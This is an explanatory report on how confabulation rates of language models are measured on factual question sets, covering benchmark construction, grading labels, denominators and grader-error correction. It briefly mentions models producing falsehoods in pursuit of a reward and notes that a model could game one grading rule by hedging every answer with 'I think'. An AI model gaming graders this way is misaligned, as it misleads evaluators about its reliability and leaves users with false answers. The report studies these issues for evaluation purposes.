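# Confabulation rates on factual question sets, and how system prompts and filters lower them

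## What a confabulation rate measures

A confabulation rate is the share of a language model's output that is false but presented as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely continuation is not always true. To measure the rate, researchers ask a model a fixed set of factual questions and grade the responses. If the question is "What does PGGB stand for?", the model can give a right answer, such as Production Guild of Great Britain, give a wrong answer in the same confident tone, or respond "I don't know".

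Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put this question to three chatbots on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of them asked for more context or abstained (declined to answer for lack of knowledge).

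A grader, either a person or another model, labels each response as correct, wrong or not attempted. Coverage is the share of all questions that receive an answer, and accuracy is the share of all questions that receive a correct one. Some responses don't fit the labels well, such as "Possibly the Production Guild of Great Britain, but I'm not sure." This is a hedge, an answer that also expresses doubt. Kalai and colleagues say they deliberately kept their own categories (correct, incorrect and abstaining) simple, and they would like tests to handle hedges too.

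Abstention is also easy to confuse with a safety refusal, in which a model declines because the request is harmful, partly because some researchers call both "refusal". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates on prompts designed to extract dangerous help with biology, violence or hacking, where a higher rate is better. Those rates don't measure whether the model abstains when it lacks an answer.

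### Confabulation and hallucination

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, prefers the word "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile of generative AI, defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and treats "hallucination" as the colloquial term. A footnote records a complaint from commenters that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. ("Confabulation" comes from the study of human memory disorders, so it is not obviously an improvement.)

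AI companies still mostly use the word "hallucination". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which is close to NIST's core meaning of "confabulation". This report uses the two words interchangeably, except where a source separates them.

An influential 2024 paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserves "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they depend on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers a program uses to pick words. In the paper's example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct molecular target of the drug sotorasib, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The models in that study are now old, but *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum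 for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* still used the narrow sense in April 2026.

The narrow sense excludes errors that a model makes consistently. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data will keep repeating it, and Farquhar and colleagues think it unhelpful to group this with guessing. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

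A guess about PGGB and a learned misconception each add one to the error count, because the grader only checks whether the response matches a reference answer. The difference matters for catching errors. When the question is asked again, a guess tends to change, while a misconception stays the same. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that consistent errors can therefore escape any check that looks for agreement between repeated answers. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that next-word training creates pressure towards false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true, so cleaning up the training data would not remove the guesses.

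### False to the world or false to a document

An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about a text in which Google was founded in 2001 and answers 1998, the actual year. RAGTruth is a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that it counts a true statement as a hallucination whenever the supplied text does not support it. NIST's definition of confabulation covers factual errors, unfaithfulness to a source and self-contradiction.

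*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that is inconsistent with something the model has had access to, either the user's input ("intrinsic" hallucination) or the training data ("extrinsic"). A false statement that agrees with the training data is therefore a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The correct answer was Paris when the paper was written, but the model's answer was consistent with its training data. The paper contrasts this with a model that praises the novels on sale at Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong.

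This restriction is sensible because the remedies differ. Abstaining when unsure will stop a model from inventing bookshops, but it won't teach the model anything about the Olympics. The restriction is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object that a model may have learned about the same subject from other sources, so a mismatch with a Wikipedia article does not prove a mismatch with the training data.

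*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers all of these cases. It defines a hallucination as a claim that is false relative to a stated "reference world", and it requires the test's designer to state which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In the Google example, 1998 is an error if the supplied document takes precedence and correct if the historical record does. The definition does not settle which choice is right, but it requires whoever publishes a rate to state the choice.

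Factual question sets measure whether an answer matches the real world, or more exactly, a reference answer from a source the test's makers trust. The Tokyo answer is wrong by that standard, whatever the training data contained. This report mainly covers errors of this kind. It also covers answers that don't match a document, where a search tool or an answer-checking filter supplies one.

### From memory or with search

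In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without search, documents or tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The result measures what the model has retained and how well it recognises gaps in its knowledge, so it does not apply to a chatbot that can look things up.

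Web search changes measured confabulation rates greatly, and by different amounts on different tests. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single accepted answer. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on it for GPT-5-thinking with web search, which leaves little room for improvement because about 3% of the questions are faulty. Fan and colleagues' own benchmark, HalluHard, consists of conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, in which the model must cite sources for its factual claims. On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it.

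Search left so many errors because a model can find the right source and still misreport what it says. The graders in HalluHard check whether the cited work exists and, separately, whether it supports the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper, which is real, for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires reference answers that do not change over time. A search-assisted test therefore partly measures how accurately a model reads, so its rate is not directly comparable to a closed-book rate.

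### What the rate counts

Two tests that agree on what an error is can still give different rates for the same responses, because they may divide the errors by different totals. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%. OpenAI calls the 26%, the share of all questions answered wrongly, the hallucination rate. Dividing the wrong answers by the 48% of questions the model attempted gives 54%. Dividing them by the 78% it did not answer correctly, including abstentions, gives 33%.

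Each of these denominators is in use. *KGHaluBench* (2026) subtracts abstentions from the total before dividing, so its rate for whether a model has the basic facts about a subject is per attempted answer. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct. On their test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all questions, not four in five.

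Longer responses raise a further problem, because one response can contain many claims, some true and some false. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* counts the same traffic in two ways:

| Model | Incorrect claims, as a share of claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
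| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

Of the two older models, o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but somewhat worse per response. Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained between seven and eight claims on average. If 4.5% of those claims were wrong and the errors were independent, nearly 30% of responses would contain at least one. The reported 4.8% is far lower, partly because the response count includes only major errors. Wrong claims probably also cluster in the same few responses. Converting a rate per claim into a rate per response requires knowing how the errors are distributed.

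Counting by conversation would give yet another figure, because one false claim would fail a whole conversation, however long. HalluHard contains 950 conversations, but its 30% is a share of smaller units. For law, research and medicine, the units are the individual claims that the graders could extract and verify, and for programming they are whole responses.

A confabulation rate depends as much on the test material as on the unit counted. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports how often a response contains any factual error, measured on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. The company warns that these rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. An overall rate also depends on the mix of questions, because the same model can do much better on some kinds than on others. In one of the HalluWorld tests, which asks about objects and events in a small simulated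 grid, Liu and colleagues found an overall hallucination rate of 5.0% for GPT-5.5. The rate was 25.3% on questions about cause and effect, and 0.1% on questions that tested whether the model recognised missing evidence.

### From question set to residual rate

Every confabulation rate therefore depends on the questions, the reference answers, the fixed conditions under which the model responds (including whether it can search), the grader's labels, and which of the denominators above is used.

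A developer can try to lower the rate without retraining the model by changing the system prompt or adding a post-filter. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, such as an instruction to abstain when unsure. A post-filter checks the finished answer and passes, blocks or corrects it. The residual rate is the share of answers users receive that still contain errors.

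Terven and colleagues measured this last link in a closed-book test of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 2,000 trivia questions. They compared two filters, each of which released an answer only if its estimated chance of being correct exceeded a set threshold. A simple filter based on the model's own assessment of its answers released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. A separately trained filter released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong.

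The residual rate fell by more than a third, but the number of wrong answers that got through barely changed, from about 4.6 per 100 questions with the simple filter to 4.5 with the trained one. The rate fell almost entirely because the trained filter let through more correct answers, about 26 per 100 questions instead of 16. The trained filter also beat the simple one on a second question set, NQ-Open, but on a score that penalises mistakes it still did worse than a system that never answers.

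## How the question sets are built

Questions in a confabulation test must let a grader tell right answers from wrong ones with little room for dispute. Many ordinary questions are too ambiguous for this. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. To avoid such ambiguity, they told their question writers to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

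The answer also has to stay the same over time. For example, Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* changes between seasons, so a question about her partner has to specify the season. Wei and colleagues banned the phrase "as of 2023", which would also have fixed the answer, because it would have made the set contrived. Every answer needed a supporting web page.

A question can satisfy all of this and still test the wrong thing. One draft question for AA-Omniscience asked for the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. The answer is short and checkable, but a programmer could know Python thoroughly without knowing it. Jackson and colleagues rule out such questions because they depend on a particular source. They make an exception for fields such as law, where knowing the subject includes knowing the contents of particular statutory sections.

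### SimpleQA: questions written by hand

SimpleQA is now mainly of historical interest because its questions were chosen to be difficult for models that are long out of date, but later sets are still built with its procedure or a corrected version of it.

OpenAI employed people it calls AI trainers to write the questions. After drafting a question and its answer, a trainer looked at responses from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in some easier questions, so that the set could also be used to compare small models.

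ChatGPT screened the drafts for missing units, multiple answers and answers likely to change. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

As a final check, a third trainer answered a random sample of 1,000 of the surviving questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and found that the grader had misjudged 15, and that the trainer had given an incomplete answer to seven and misread a source on six. The other 28 involved faulty questions, which is the basis for the estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, for instance about whether a distance between two cities meant driving or flying. On others, reputable sources disagreed, as history.com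 and Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. A question about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had two right answers, 2014 and 2015.

### SimpleQA Verified: repairing the set

Checking questions one at a time can't reveal that too many of them are alike. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) counted 119 SimpleQA questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*. They suspect that the question writers had poor incentives. Almost a third of all SimpleQA answers were dates, so a model that is weak on dates would do badly overall.

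They cut the set to 1,000 questions in stages:

| Stage | Problem it addressed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | Several questions drawn from the same page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | Near-duplicates, such as the Colombian municipalities | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | Near-duplicates that the previous stage missed | 2,664 |
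| Remove questions that rely on certain websites | Publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance answer types and topics | Too many dates and names, too much science and technology | 1,218 |
| Check answers that are not numbers | Ambiguous questions and conflicting sources | 1,117 |
| Check answers that are numbers | Sources more than 5% away from the reference answer | 1,073 |
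| Drop the easiest questions | The cleaning had made the set easier | 1,000 |

Haas and colleagues used a model to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed questions whose lists were too similar. They also compared the questions' wording and reviewed the matches by hand. The stage that dealt with publishers made the second-largest cut, removing 809 questions, none of them for being faulty, so the difference between the two sets is only partly due to quality.

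Before the last stage, Haas and colleagues replaced many exact figures in the answer key with ranges. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 had been 8,282, so an answer of 8,333 was marked wrong. Under the new key, anything from 8,199 to 8,365 is correct. Small counts still need an exact match, and very large quantities get a margin of about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on those attempted. The last stage removed 73 questions that several leading models had all answered correctly, which lowered the same model's score to 55.6.

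### AA-Omniscience: questions written by a program

Writing and checking thousands of questions by hand is slow, and extending the set to a new subject means doing it again. Jackson and colleagues automated most of this work for AA-Omniscience. They chose six broad fields that account for 44% of US wages and collected authoritative sources, such as official software documentation. An agent built on GPT-5 then drafted questions from those sources and revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or tied to a source. People only reviewed and validated the results.

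One draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" (Remoteness concerns how far down a chain of consequences a party remains liable.) Many cases have addressed it, so the agent changed the question to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" The agent removed another question, about how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a price of 70 cents per pound, instead of rewriting it.

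The agent also tested each question on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit models of the GPT-5 family because GPT-5 was used in every step. They suggest dividing the writing among several models in future.

### Why a hard set gives a high rate

All three sets favour questions that models get wrong. This makes sense for comparing the best models, because a question that every model answers correctly can't distinguish them. But it means that the error rate depends on both the model and the question set.

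Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 ordinary questions correctly. If a test maker then removes 90 of those 95 because earlier models also got them right, the model's error rate rises from 5% to 50%, although its answers have not changed. Similarly, an error rate on SimpleQA, which consists mostly of obscure facts, does not show how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues warn that even their classification of models as more or less reliable may not hold for a question set of different difficulty.

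The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis changed the difficulty of its AA-Omniscience test in October 2026. Some questions were saturated, meaning that models answered them too reliably for the scores to distinguish one model from another. The company removed these, corrected some faulty questions and added new ones. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the resulting version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Most models scored lower on the new version, and the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the change in the questions rather than to any decline in the models.

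A made-up example shows how the drop happens. A model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is 20 points. The test maker then removes 20 questions that every model gets right. The model now has 30 right and 30 wrong out of 80, so its net score is zero, and the share of all questions it answers wrongly rises from 30% to 37.5%. Its hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it stays at 60%, or 30 out of 50, because that rate ignores correct answers. The rate could still change if the model found it harder to recognise that it didn't know the answers to the new questions, so Artificial Analysis is right to say that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

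Choosing questions that particular models failed may also bias a comparison against those models. Wei and colleagues worried about this because they had selected questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. They were somewhat reassured that Anthropic's models of the time, which were not used in the selection, also did poorly.

When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions for SimpleQA Verified, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost at least 4 points, while the average over all models hardly changed. The selection may well explain part of this pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because the newer Gemini models showed no significant drop.

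*KGHaluBench* estimates how difficult its questions are and corrects for it. For each test, a program draws new subjects from a large database of linked facts and asks about three facts for each, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. It estimates how well known each subject is, partly from page views, and how hard facts of that kind are to recall. A formula combines the two estimates into a difficulty between 0 and 1, which scales the model's accuracy so that tests with different questions are easier to compare. However, the formula's weights come partly from average scores on each kind of subject and fact, so the estimated difficulty depends partly on how models have performed.

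### Wrong keys, leaked questions and old facts

A wrong answer key turns a correct response into a recorded hallucination. Selecting for difficulty makes this worse, because a question with a wrong key looks very hard, and better models fail it more consistently. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents the effect in image recognition. In a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong, human checkers found that about 41% of the labels were wrong.

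Something similar probably happened with SimpleQA Verified. When Haas and colleagues checked the remaining 1,218 questions for ambiguity and conflicting sources, they removed 145 (12%), four times the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the original set. The two checks differed, and the later one may have been stricter, but the earlier stages of selection had also repeatedly favoured questions that good models were marked wrong on.

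Errors in an answer key also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in well-known sets, including the mathematics set GSM8K, reappear in newer sets built from them, sometimes in many generated variants. By then, people tend to assume the original labels are correct.

Errors in the answer key matter more when the rate being measured is low. If a model answers 40% of questions wrongly, a key with 3% of its entries wrong makes little difference. But a developer can't use that key to show that fewer than 2% of a system's answers are wrong until someone has checked the disputed items by hand.

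Leaked questions lower the measured confabulation rate. If a model's training data included a published question and its answer, a correct response shows only that the model memorised the test. This is called contamination. Learning the same fact from Wikipedia is not contamination, since a closed-book test is supposed to measure retained knowledge. To limit contamination, Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions, and version 1.1 drops those 600.

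Version 1.1 has its own public sample. At its launch, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie exactly on a straight line. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions. This difference is more useful than the correlation for detecting a leak, because memorisation would raise the public scores. The comparison is good evidence that the public sample represents the whole set fairly. Showing that the sample had not leaked would require a later comparison, because at launch developers could not yet have trained on the newly published questions.

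If a set includes only questions whose answers never change, its answer key stays valid for years. But the set can't measure how a model handles recent events or facts that have changed since its training, where it is likely to make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues favoured recent facts, yet fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions had answers that first became available in 2025. KGHaluBench draws new questions each time, partly to address this problem.

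Most of these sets are also in English. Jackson and colleagues note that many of their sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, which limits what the results show about other languages and cultures. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) applied the short-answer format to questions in Chinese and tested more than 40 models, all now old. The short-answer format also limits what the results show. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

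### Questions that have no answer

On SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, whether a model should abstain depends on what it knows. Some sets also include questions that nobody could answer as asked, so a model should abstain on them whatever it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The owner doesn't give the dog's weight, so any definite dose is a guess.

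AbstentionBench brings together 20 existing or adapted datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Kirichenko and colleagues searched the research literature, drew up a shortlist of 82 datasets, and kept those in which abstaining was the right response to at least some questions. They sort the reasons for abstaining into six overlapping groups:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise, such as "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?";
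- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information lacks a necessary detail, as with the dog;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Some of the unanswerable questions are damaged versions of answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues copied mathematics and science problems that open with some background and end with a question, then deleted the background from the copies. They also copied medical questions and deleted everything about the patient. The originals stay in the set because a model that abstained every time would handle all the unanswerable questions correctly but fail the rest.

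Deleting the background doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected a version of Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries made sense without any background. They also left out a group of questions about dates because those had several right answers, which is a reason to give more than one answer rather than abstain. They excluded questions that call for a safety refusal as well.

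AbstentionBench's definition of abstention is broader than the one used elsewhere in this report. It includes correcting a false premise ("Leopards don't have wings"), asking for missing information such as the dog's weight, and giving a partial answer with clear caveats. A good result therefore shows that a model notices defective questions, which is a different skill from recognising that it has forgotten, or never learned, an obscure date. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, often register internally that it can't be solved and still fail to abstain.

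The type of question matters here as much as difficulty does in the other sets. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models they tested, including GPT-4o and o1, almost always abstained on one collection of questions about unknowable facts but almost never on the medical questions with the patient's details removed.

AbstentionBench's questions can also leak into training data, since all of its material is public. The Tülu models that Kirichenko and colleagues evaluated were trained on similar questions, drawn from the training examples of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's component datasets.

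The labels can go out of date too. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 editions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions about current affairs. Where the answer had changed, they labelled the question as one on which a model should abstain, because the models they were testing had finished training too early to know the new answer. A model trained in 2026 may well know it, but under the old label a correct answer would still be scored as a failure to abstain.

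## How answers are graded

The instructions that come with a question affect the confabulation rate before anyone grades an answer. Jackson and colleagues tell models the subject of each AA-Omniscience question and ask them to give only the answer and to abstain when unsure. On SimpleQA Verified, models receive only the question. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) ask for a short, realistic answer to each of 827 questions in Arabic and don't mention abstaining.

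Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions and has to guess on the other 40, with a quarter of its guesses being right. If it answers everything, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If the instructions lead it to abstain on half of the guesses, it gets about 65 right and 15 wrong. This halves the share of questions answered wrong without any change in the model's knowledge.

Without instructions on whether to guess, models differ widely in how many questions they attempt. Haas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, while Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5%. Questions asked without such instructions therefore measure a model's default willingness to guess as well as its knowledge. Explicit instructions narrow this difference but don't remove it. On the original AA-Omniscience, the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions,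 and every other model attempted at least 65%.

Chance affects scores much less. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models through their test ten times and the scores hardly changed, so they grade one answer per question. Fan and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard was 60.0% at the lowest temperature and 59.6% at a much higher one.

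### Labels for short answers

Most short-answer tests use another language model as the grader. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a label without looking anything up. HalluScore also includes a short explanation of each reference answer, partly to help model graders, although human annotators graded the responses in HalluScore's own study.

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. AA-Omniscience adds "partially correct" for answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model responds that it can't be certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

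The boundaries between these labels are not always clear. Jackson and colleagues instruct the grader to mark 100.2 million as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, because the two agree to the last significant figure. In a later example, 28.1 million is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because it gives more detail than the question requires. Neither label counts as a wrong answer, so this inconsistency mainly affects accuracy. A third example is more worrying because it accepts 1.75 metres for someone who is 1.73 metres tall, which the rule about significant figures should exclude. Haas and colleagues use the same example but state an acceptable range of 1.72 to 1.74 metres.

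### The hard cases

Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader label each response ten times at a high temperature to find the responses it graded least consistently. They read these responses, found a few recurring patterns, and rewrote the grading instructions to deal with them.

Some responses added details to a correct answer. One model, asked who governed Assam from February to May 1949, correctly named Sri Prakasa but said he stayed in office until May 1950. Under the new instructions, the grader ignores everything except the part that answers the question, unless the rest contradicts the reference answer, so a response can contain a false detail and still count as correct.

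Vague numbers are graded leniently. If a paper has 120,000 citations and the acceptable range is 118,000 to 122,000, an answer of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer. This seems too generous, since the word "around" hardly excuses an answer that is a sixth too low.

A model might also list several guesses, one of which may be right. If it settles on one, the grader judges that answer. Otherwise the response counts as not attempted, and the list earns no credit.

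Other responses assert that the information doesn't exist. One model, asked how many years Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, responded that the show never gives an exact number. The reference answer is seven. Haas and colleagues added examples that steer the grader towards "not attempted" for evasive responses like this. But if the reference answer is right, the model made a false statement about the show, which a "not attempted" label doesn't record.

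Martin Monperrus tests models by asking them for biographical facts about himself. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus considers this true, since he is not a public figure, but still counts it as a different kind of failure because the model supplied no biographical information.

### Wrong answers given with doubt

The two tests differ most on wrong answers that come with a warning. On SimpleQA Verified, expressing doubt doesn't change the grade once the model has committed to an answer. "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" is graded incorrect even if the model advises the user to check, while the right names with the same kind of warning are graded correct.

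Alansari and Luqman count a response as a hallucination only if the model presents an unsupported claim as fact. If it gives a wrong answer while expressing uncertainty, they call the response an error but not a hallucination. Applying both sets of rules to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children gives these results:

| Response | SimpleQA Verified | HalluScore |
|---|---|---|
| The right names, with a warning that the model is unsure | Correct | No hallucination |
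| A wrong name, with the same warning | Incorrect | Error, but no hallucination |
| Several possible pairs of names, with no choice between them | Not attempted | No hallucination |
| "He has no children" | Incorrect | Hallucination |
| The right names, plus a false detail about something else | Correct | No hallucination, plus a separate note of the false detail |

The HalluScore rule is closer to the usual definition of confabulation, a falsehood presented as fact. However, a model could lower its hallucination rate under this rule by attaching "I think" to every answer. Alansari and Luqman prevent one version of this by counting answers that begin with phrases like "many people believe" as hallucinations. The SimpleQA Verified rule is harder to exploit, but it gives a model no credit for warning the user that an answer may be wrong.

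AA-Omniscience falls somewhere between them. In one of its grading examples, a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment about fake barns but suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, but the response counts as not attempted because the model said it didn't know.

On HalluScore, the rate of factual hallucination ranged from 25.2% for GPT-5 to 85.0% for Noon, a model built for Arabic. These rates would be higher if doubtful wrong answers counted. The rates are high partly because Alansari and Luqman kept a question from their first batch only if at least three of the 17 models they were testing had hallucinated on it, and wrote the remaining 500 questions to target the weaknesses they had found.

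False details attached to right answers were much rarer. Grok 4 had the highest rate, apparently 4%. (Alansari and Luqman print 0.04%, but that would be a third of one response out of 827.) Claude Opus 4's answers averaged about 25 words, and its rate was 3%, while GPT-5's averaged about 8 words, and its rate was 1%. Longer answers give a model more chances to add false details.

### How often the grader is wrong

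Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it matched human grading better than three other models did, including GPT-5. They don't report how often it agreed with people.

In the final check of 1,000 answers described earlier, SimpleQA's grader wrongly rejected 15, or roughly 1.5%. Wei and colleagues reviewed only the rejected answers, so their check doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

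A grader's published rate of agreement with human graders can mislead when errors are rare. If 3% of a system's answers are wrong, a grader that labels every answer correct will agree with human graders 97% of the time and catch no errors. It is more useful to know what share of wrong answers the grader catches and what share of good answers it wrongly flags.

Suppose a grader flags 95% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones. A system gives 10,000 answers, of which 300 (3%) are wrong. The grader flags 285 of the wrong answers and 194 of the 9,700 correct ones, for a total of 479 reported errors. The reported error rate is 4.8%, about 60% higher than the true rate, and about two in five of the flagged answers are correct.

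The reported rate has two parts, the errors caught and the good answers flagged:

observed rate = 0.95 × true rate + 0.02 × (1 − true rate)

This simplifies to 0.02 + 0.93 × true rate. Rearranging it gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − 0.02) / 0.93

If a grader catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, an observed rate of 4.79% gives a true rate of (0.0479 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.03, or 3%. The same formula works for any other grader, with the share of wrong answers it catches in place of 0.95 and the share of good answers it wrongly flags in place of 0.02. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

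With this grader, a system that made no errors would still have a reported rate of 2%. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If the true rate fell by two-thirds, from 3% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 4.8% to 2.9%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on both figures, but when errors are rare, the share of good answers wrongly flagged matters far more. If the grader in the example actually catches 90% of wrong answers instead of 95%, the corrected rate rises only from 3.0% to 3.2%. If it wrongly flags 3% of good answers instead of 2%, the corrected rate falls to 1.9%.

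To estimate both figures, people have to regrade a random sample that includes answers the grader accepted. The sample has to be large. If the grader flagged four of the 200 good answers in a sample, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, the formula turns an observed rate of 4.8% into a negative number. The sample should also resemble the test, because a grader that handles dates well may do worse on chemical names.

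These mistakes matter more as models improve. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists these leaders:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate (lowest first) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it can be sensitive to good answers that the grader rejects.

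If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40, its hallucination rate should be zero. But if the grader wrongly flags 2% of the correct answers, it will record 1.2 errors on average among the 41.2 responses it doesn't mark correct. That gives a hallucination rate of about 3%, not far below Gemini 4 Argon's 4%. Artificial Analysis's grader may well be more accurate than this, but at such low rates, someone should check the flagged answers by hand before concluding that one model is better than another.

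### Splitting long answers into claims

A grader splits a long response into atomic claims, statements small enough to check separately, because it can't compare the whole response with a single reference answer. For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911" contains three claims. Fan and colleagues describe this as the standard method for open-ended answers. The method goes back to two systems, FActScore (2023) and the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024).

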